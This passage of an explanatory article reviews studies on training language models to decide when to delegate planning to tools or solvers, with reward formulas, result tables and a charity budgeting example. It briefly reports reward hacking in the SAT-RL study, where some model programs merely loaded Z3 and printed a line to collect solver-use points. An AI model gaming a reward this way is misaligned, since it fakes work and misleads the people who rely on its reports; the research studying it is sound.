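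| Task | Told to use text | Told to use code | AutoGen prompt | Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 38 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Game of 24 | 23 | 5 | 88 | 18 |
| BoxLift | 57 | 30 | 21 | 50 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 50 | 42 |

Telling a model to write code didn't ensure that the code searched for a solution. A good program for the Game of 24 tries every combination of numbers and operations, but the models often wrote programs that only tested a guess. For the charity, such a program would add up the cost of A+B+D without checking any other plan.

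With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers without code and large numbers with it. It made its mistakes on medium-sized numbers, where it relied too much on its own arithmetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini switched to code at smaller numbers and got every multiplication right.

Each model also rated its confidence in solving the task with code and with text, then used the method it rated higher. On a scale where 100 means matching the best method on every task, this approach averaged 69.4 across the six models, while simply asking the question averaged 72.8. That fits the later evidence that models are poor at predicting their own success.

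### From a trained guide to a trained model

In *CodeSteer*, some of the same researchers (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) next trained a second model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, to make the decision for GPT-4o. After each answer, the Llama model either accepts it or prompts GPT-4o to try again, with guidance on whether to use code or text.

The guide first learned from 12,000 successful examples and then from pairs of better and worse instructions. A conversation that ended in round $i$ scored $15 - i$ if the answer was right and $-i$ if it was wrong. A wrong answer in round 2 therefore scored higher than a wrong answer in round 5, so the guide could have learned to give up early. To prevent this, the researchers dropped every pair in which neither option had a positive score.

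With the guide, GPT-4o's average score rose from 53.3 to 86.4, on the same kind of scale as before. The guide did nearly as well on nine new tasks (81.3) as on the 28 it had trained on (88.1). But the guide did more than choose between code and text. A model trained to make that choice once, at the start, scored 77.9. Without the component that has GPT-4o check its answers with code, CodeSteer scored 75.0.

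The gains were also much smaller in planning. GPT-4o's score rose from 0 to 100 percent on Sudoku, which a short standard program can solve, but only from 43 to 52 percent on Blocksworld. On BoxNet, a robot-planning task, it fell from 37 to 29 percent.

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the answering model itself, without the guide. They trained on 107 reasoning and planning tasks and tested on 37 others. The table shows average accuracy on the test tasks for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

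| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Text only, no training | 44.1 |
| With code, no training | 44.4 |
| After imitating GPT-4o's successful solutions | 60.1 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning as well | 63.6 |
| After reinforcement learning on selected problems first | 72.4 |

Access to code was worth almost nothing until the model had learned to use it. Ordinary reinforcement learning added little because it learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, and on many problems the attempts all succeeded or all failed. The researchers therefore started with problems that had a high value of

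$$4p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. The value is 1 when half the attempts succeed and 0.19 when 95 percent do. That is awkward for the charity, because a 5 percent error rate is already too high when the deposit is at stake, and such requests come late in this kind of training.

Of the training studies, this one comes closest to planning with hard constraints. A plan earned the main reward only if it met every constraint and goal. The model lost a little reward if it broke the required format or took more than six turns. It also began writing programs to check its own answers, although it wasn't directly rewarded for doing so. In one Blocksworld problem, its first search program ran out of time, so it wrote a faster one and then a third program that confirmed the plan.

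The scores still don't show whether the model delegates when it should, since better code would raise them even if its decisions about when to write code stayed the same.

### Marking what a model can do alone

A more direct approach is to give the model examples of when it needs a tool. The idea goes back at least to *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), which trained a model to decide which tool to call, when to call it and how to use the result. The model needed only a handful of demonstrations for each of its tools, which included a calculator.

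*SMART* (2025) applies the idea to tool overuse. Its dataset has more than 3,000 questions in three domains, chosen to contrast what models do well with what they do poorly. Each solution separates the steps that need a tool from those a model can complete with its own knowledge.

Labels like these go out of date as models improve. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act Wisely* that many existing datasets record weaker models using tools on simple questions, so a stronger model trained on them learns to use tools when it doesn't need them. They had their own model answer each question eight times without tools and removed the questions it always got right.

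This ties the label to the model that will use it. But as in Cheng and colleagues' study, the number of attempts implicitly sets a threshold. Eight attempts are too few when the deposit is at stake, because a model that gets a request wrong 10 percent of the time would still pass all eight 43 percent of the time.

### Charging for calls

Reinforcement learning can teach the decision without labels. It usually works in four steps:

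1. The model attempts the same request several times, sometimes with the solver and sometimes without.
2. A verifier gives each valid plan 1 point and each invalid plan 0.
3. The software subtracts a charge $k$ from attempts that used the solver.
4. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In GRPO, a common method of this kind, the fourth step uses

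$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation come from all the attempts at that request. The larger $A_i$ is, the harder training pushes the model towards attempts like it.

The average reward is $1 - u$ for an unaided attempt and $1 - d - k$ for a delegated one, so delegating is better when $u > d + k$. This matches the delegation rule if $k = c/L$. The charge $k$ should be 0.005 when a mistake would lose the 200-pound deposit and 0.20 for the rough draft.

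Too large a penalty on solver calls trains a model to work alone when it should delegate. Suppose a model gets 30 percent of hard requests wrong when it works alone and 3 percent wrong when it uses the solver. Using the solver takes three calls, and a developer who wants to save computing time subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each call. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0, the solver raises the expected reward by 0.27 but incurs a penalty of 0.3, so training favors working alone.

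| Route | Correct | Charge | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Solver | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The model learns to skip the solver. With the deposit at stake, that costs the charity 60 pounds per request instead of 7.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make even the right charge fail. Suppose the model errs on 10 percent of requests without the solver, the deposit is at stake, and each group has four unaided attempts and four with the solver. In 58 percent of groups, all eight plans are valid. Each unaided attempt then earns 1.000 and each attempt with the solver earns 0.995. Because nothing else varies, the formula turns that gap into $+1$ for every unaided attempt and $-1$ for every attempt with the solver. When one unaided attempt fails, the formula gives an average of $-0.37$ for the unaided attempts and $+0.37$ for those with the solver. Most of the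 updates, including the strongest ones, therefore push the model away from a solver that it needs.

### Scoring accuracy and cost separately

Yan and colleagues object to the single reward for related reasons. A heavy charge discourages useful calls, while a light one gets lost in the variation between right and wrong answers. Their method, HDPO, computes two separate scores. The first compares all the attempts on accuracy. The second compares only the correct attempts, giving each

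$$\frac{1}{T+1}$$

where $T$ is the number of tool calls. A wrong answer can't earn anything for being quick, and if fewer than two attempts are correct, the second score is zero. Training adds the two results with weights of 1 and 0.15, so when all eight of the charity's plans are valid, the push against the solver is only 0.15 instead of 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads both images and text, to use code and search tools. In their headline comparison, its tool-call rate was 98 percent after ordinary GRPO and 2 percent after HDPO. The next table shows the model's accuracy on three image benchmarks for different weights on the second score, where a weight of zero is ordinary GRPO.

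| Weight on saving calls | V* (small details) | CharXiv (charts) | MathVista (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| 0.10 | 88.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

Accuracy went up while calls went down, which suggests that many of the calls were useless or harmful. But the model scored 86.4 percent on V* before this training, so most of those questions probably didn't need a tool. A 2 percent call rate would be alarming in a model that plans the charity's budget, because that work needs a tool much more often.

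HDPO also has no place for the charity's costs. Take a large group of attempts, half of them unaided and half with the solver. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of success across the group, the accuracy score pushes towards the solver by $(u-d)/2\sigma$ on average, and the efficiency score pushes away from it by $0.15\sqrt{(1-u)(1-d)}$. With $d$ at 0.03, this gives:

| Unaided error rate | Push towards the solver | Push away from it |
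|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The model would learn to use the solver only when its own error rate was above about 10 percent. That cutoff is too high for the deposit, where the threshold is 3.5 percent, and too low for the rough draft, where it is 23 percent. The price of a call doesn't affect the cutoff, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the price out when there are only two routes. A developer could adjust the weight of 0.15, but no single value would suit both requests.

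### Adjusting the charge to the difficulty

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make the charge smaller on harder questions. Their method, EAPO, forbids tools in at least two of the 16 attempts at each question, since models that have learned to rely on tools may hardly ever try without them. It measures difficulty $h$ as the share of all 16 attempts that fail and multiplies each attempt's reward by

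$$h + (1-h)\,e^{-(c_i - c_{\min})}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of calls in the attempt and $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any correct attempt. If every attempt without tools fails and a correct attempt uses one call, that call carries no penalty, so training doesn't discourage the model from calling a solver it clearly needs.

One lucky guess removes this protection. Suppose 14 attempts use the solver once and all succeed, while one of the two unaided attempts also succeeds. Then $c_{\min}$ is 0 and $h$ is 1/16, so each correct plan from the solver receives a reward of 0.41. The two unaided attempts receive 1 and 0, an average of 0.50. Training would favor guessing, although the guesses fail half the time. The request looks easy only because the measure of difficulty includes solver-aided attempts. A developer could fix this by measuring difficulty on the unaided attempts alone, but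 two attempts are too few for a reliable estimate.

The published tests used mathematics problems with a Python tool, scored by percentage correct, and factual questions with a search tool, scored by overlap with the right answer.

| Model and questions | GRPO: score | GRPO: calls | EAPO: score | EAPO: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 51.7 | 1.13 | 55.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, factual | 36.3 | 2.54 | 42.9 | 2.01 |
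| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 60.2 | 0.96 | 63.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual | 46.8 | 2.87 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

Most of the reduction in tool calls came from searching less often. On school arithmetic, the 7B model could answer 90.2 percent of the questions without tools, yet after EAPO it still made about one call per question. It had hardly learned to recognize when it could do a sum alone. The researchers acknowledge that most existing benchmarks contain hard questions, which makes them a poor test of tool overuse.

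### When training drifts away from tools

Training can also make a model underuse tools even when there is no penalty for using them. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, had a model declare at the start of each answer whether it would use a zoom tool on an image. Unless this was corrected, the model increasingly answered without the tool as training went on, because that earned rewards more easily while it was still learning to zoom. A model that is still bad at writing solver code could stop using solvers for the same reason.

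One remedy is to raise the bonus for whichever choice has become rare, using the tool or answering without it. If only 20 percent of attempts use the tool, the weight on the bonus for correct answers rises by 0.3 for attempts with the tool and falls by 0.3 for attempts without it. Near the end of training, the weights become equal, so the bonus no longer favors either choice.

The reward also subtracts points for a wrong answer after a tool call but not for a wrong answer without one. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid wasted calls, but it is backwards for the charity. An invalid plan loses the deposit whether or not the model called a solver, and the mistake often happens because the model skipped the solver.

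### Training that raises tool use

If calls use few resources, a developer can leave out the penalty for making them and reward only correct answers. *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, August 2026) took this approach with a calculator and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. In one version of the training, calls rose from below one per attempt to about one. The best version raised first-attempt accuracy on 1,024 new problems from 35.8 to 66.0 percent.

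The rise in calls doesn't show that the model learned when it needed a calculator. Most of its training examples contained a calculator call, often just to confirm an answer that was already right. The model may have learned to check every answer, which is a good policy when checking takes little compute.

Xu and Wang also found that training helped least on problems where all 16 sampled attempts failed, because there was no success to reinforce. A calculator can confirm a sum, but it can't work out which numbers to combine. Similarly, the charity's hardest requests need a solver because a tool that only checks plans can't produce one.

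*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trained models to use solvers of that kind. In each puzzle, the model must work out whether a list of conditions can all hold together, as in the trustees' question about 135 attendees. The training software picks one of five solvers, such as Z3, and the model must use it. The model therefore learns how to use a solver without learning to decide whether a problem needs one.

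A correct answer earned 1 point, and so did a formula logically equivalent to the one behind the puzzle. Valid formatting and code that ran earned 0.1 each. After training with this reward, Qwen3.5-9B answered 97.2 percent of the puzzles correctly, compared with 83.5 percent after more general training with tools. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0 percent without tools. On a different collection of puzzles, the trained model scored 59.9 percent, up from 33.9, so at least some of the skill carried over.

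When Sun and Meel removed the reward for equivalent formulas, accuracy fell to 91.2 percent, and the share of formulas that were equivalent fell from 94.0 to 80.6 percent. Some of the model's programs only loaded Z3 and printed a line saying so, which was enough to earn the points for using a solver. A developer who rewards delegation may therefore get solver calls that do nothing. Checking that the formulas are equivalent prevents this, but it was possible only because another program had generated the puzzles from known formulas, and the trustees' emails don't come with a known formula.

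The model could also answer "I don't know" for 0 points, while a wrong answer lost it slightly more than 1 point. Under that rule, it should answer whenever it is a little more than 50 percent sure. The penalty would have to be about 28 points for the model to answer only when its chance of error was below 3.5 percent.

### Would this help with hard constraints?

Together, the studies show that training can make a model call tools more or less often and can make the calls much more useful. They are weaker evidence that a model can learn which plans need a solver, because none of them specifically trains a model to decide whether a request with a budget or limited hours needs one. The studies that penalize calls use images, mathematics and factual questions, where the main problem is often an unnecessary call. In the charity's case, an unnecessary call costs 1 pound, while a missed one can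 cost 200 pounds.

Training a model to decide when to delegate may also help little when mistakes are expensive. Suppose the model's unaided error rate is 1 percent on half the charity's requests and 30 percent on the other half. With the deposit at stake, delegating everything costs 7 pounds per request, and delegating exactly the hard half costs an average of 4.50. But each hard request that the model fails to delegate adds 53 pounds on average. If it missed more than about 9 percent of them, the charity would do better to delegate everything, even if the model never made an unnecessary call. Before any training of this kind, the one of Cheng and colleagues' four small models that called the calculator most readily missed 24 percent of the calls it needed.

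For plans like the charity's, the more promising use of training is therefore to lower $d$ by teaching models to write faithful formal problems, while the software decides when to call the solver. Training models to make that decision makes more sense when a solver is slow or expensive, or when requests are so varied that no designer could write a rule for them.

### Testing whether the decision can be taught

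A proper test would begin with several thousand planning requests with budgets, hours or capacities. The model would plan each one 20 times without tools, and a verifier would check every plan. The researchers should record the number of failures for each request, because labeling it only "needs a solver" or "doesn't" would bring back the hidden threshold. They would measure the solver route the same way and repeat both measurements during training, since the model's own planning may improve.

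Each request would state the cost of a wrong plan and the cost of a call, and the researchers would subtract those amounts from the reward. They should not divide rewards by each group's standard deviation, because that could let tiny differences in cost dominate the updates. The same request would appear with different losses for a wrong plan, such as 5 pounds and 200 pounds. A model that had learned when to delegate would call the solver more often when the loss was 200 pounds, while one that had only learned that long requests are hard would treat both versions alike.

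The model might train on planning charity events and travel, then be tested on scheduling staff and delivery vans. Some test requests should be impossible, like the one for 135 attendees, and for these the model would need to call the solver and report that no plan exists.

The researchers would compare the trained model's average cost per request, in pounds, with the cost of always delegating, never delegating, following a designer's fixed rule, and using the same model before training. If the trained model was cheaper than all four on the new kinds of request, models could be taught when to delegate. If it was cheaper only on events and travel, a charity with steady needs might still benefit, but it would have to train the model again whenever its requests changed. If always delegating remained cheapest at the 200-pound loss, the software should delegate every request automatically instead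 of leaving the decision to the model.
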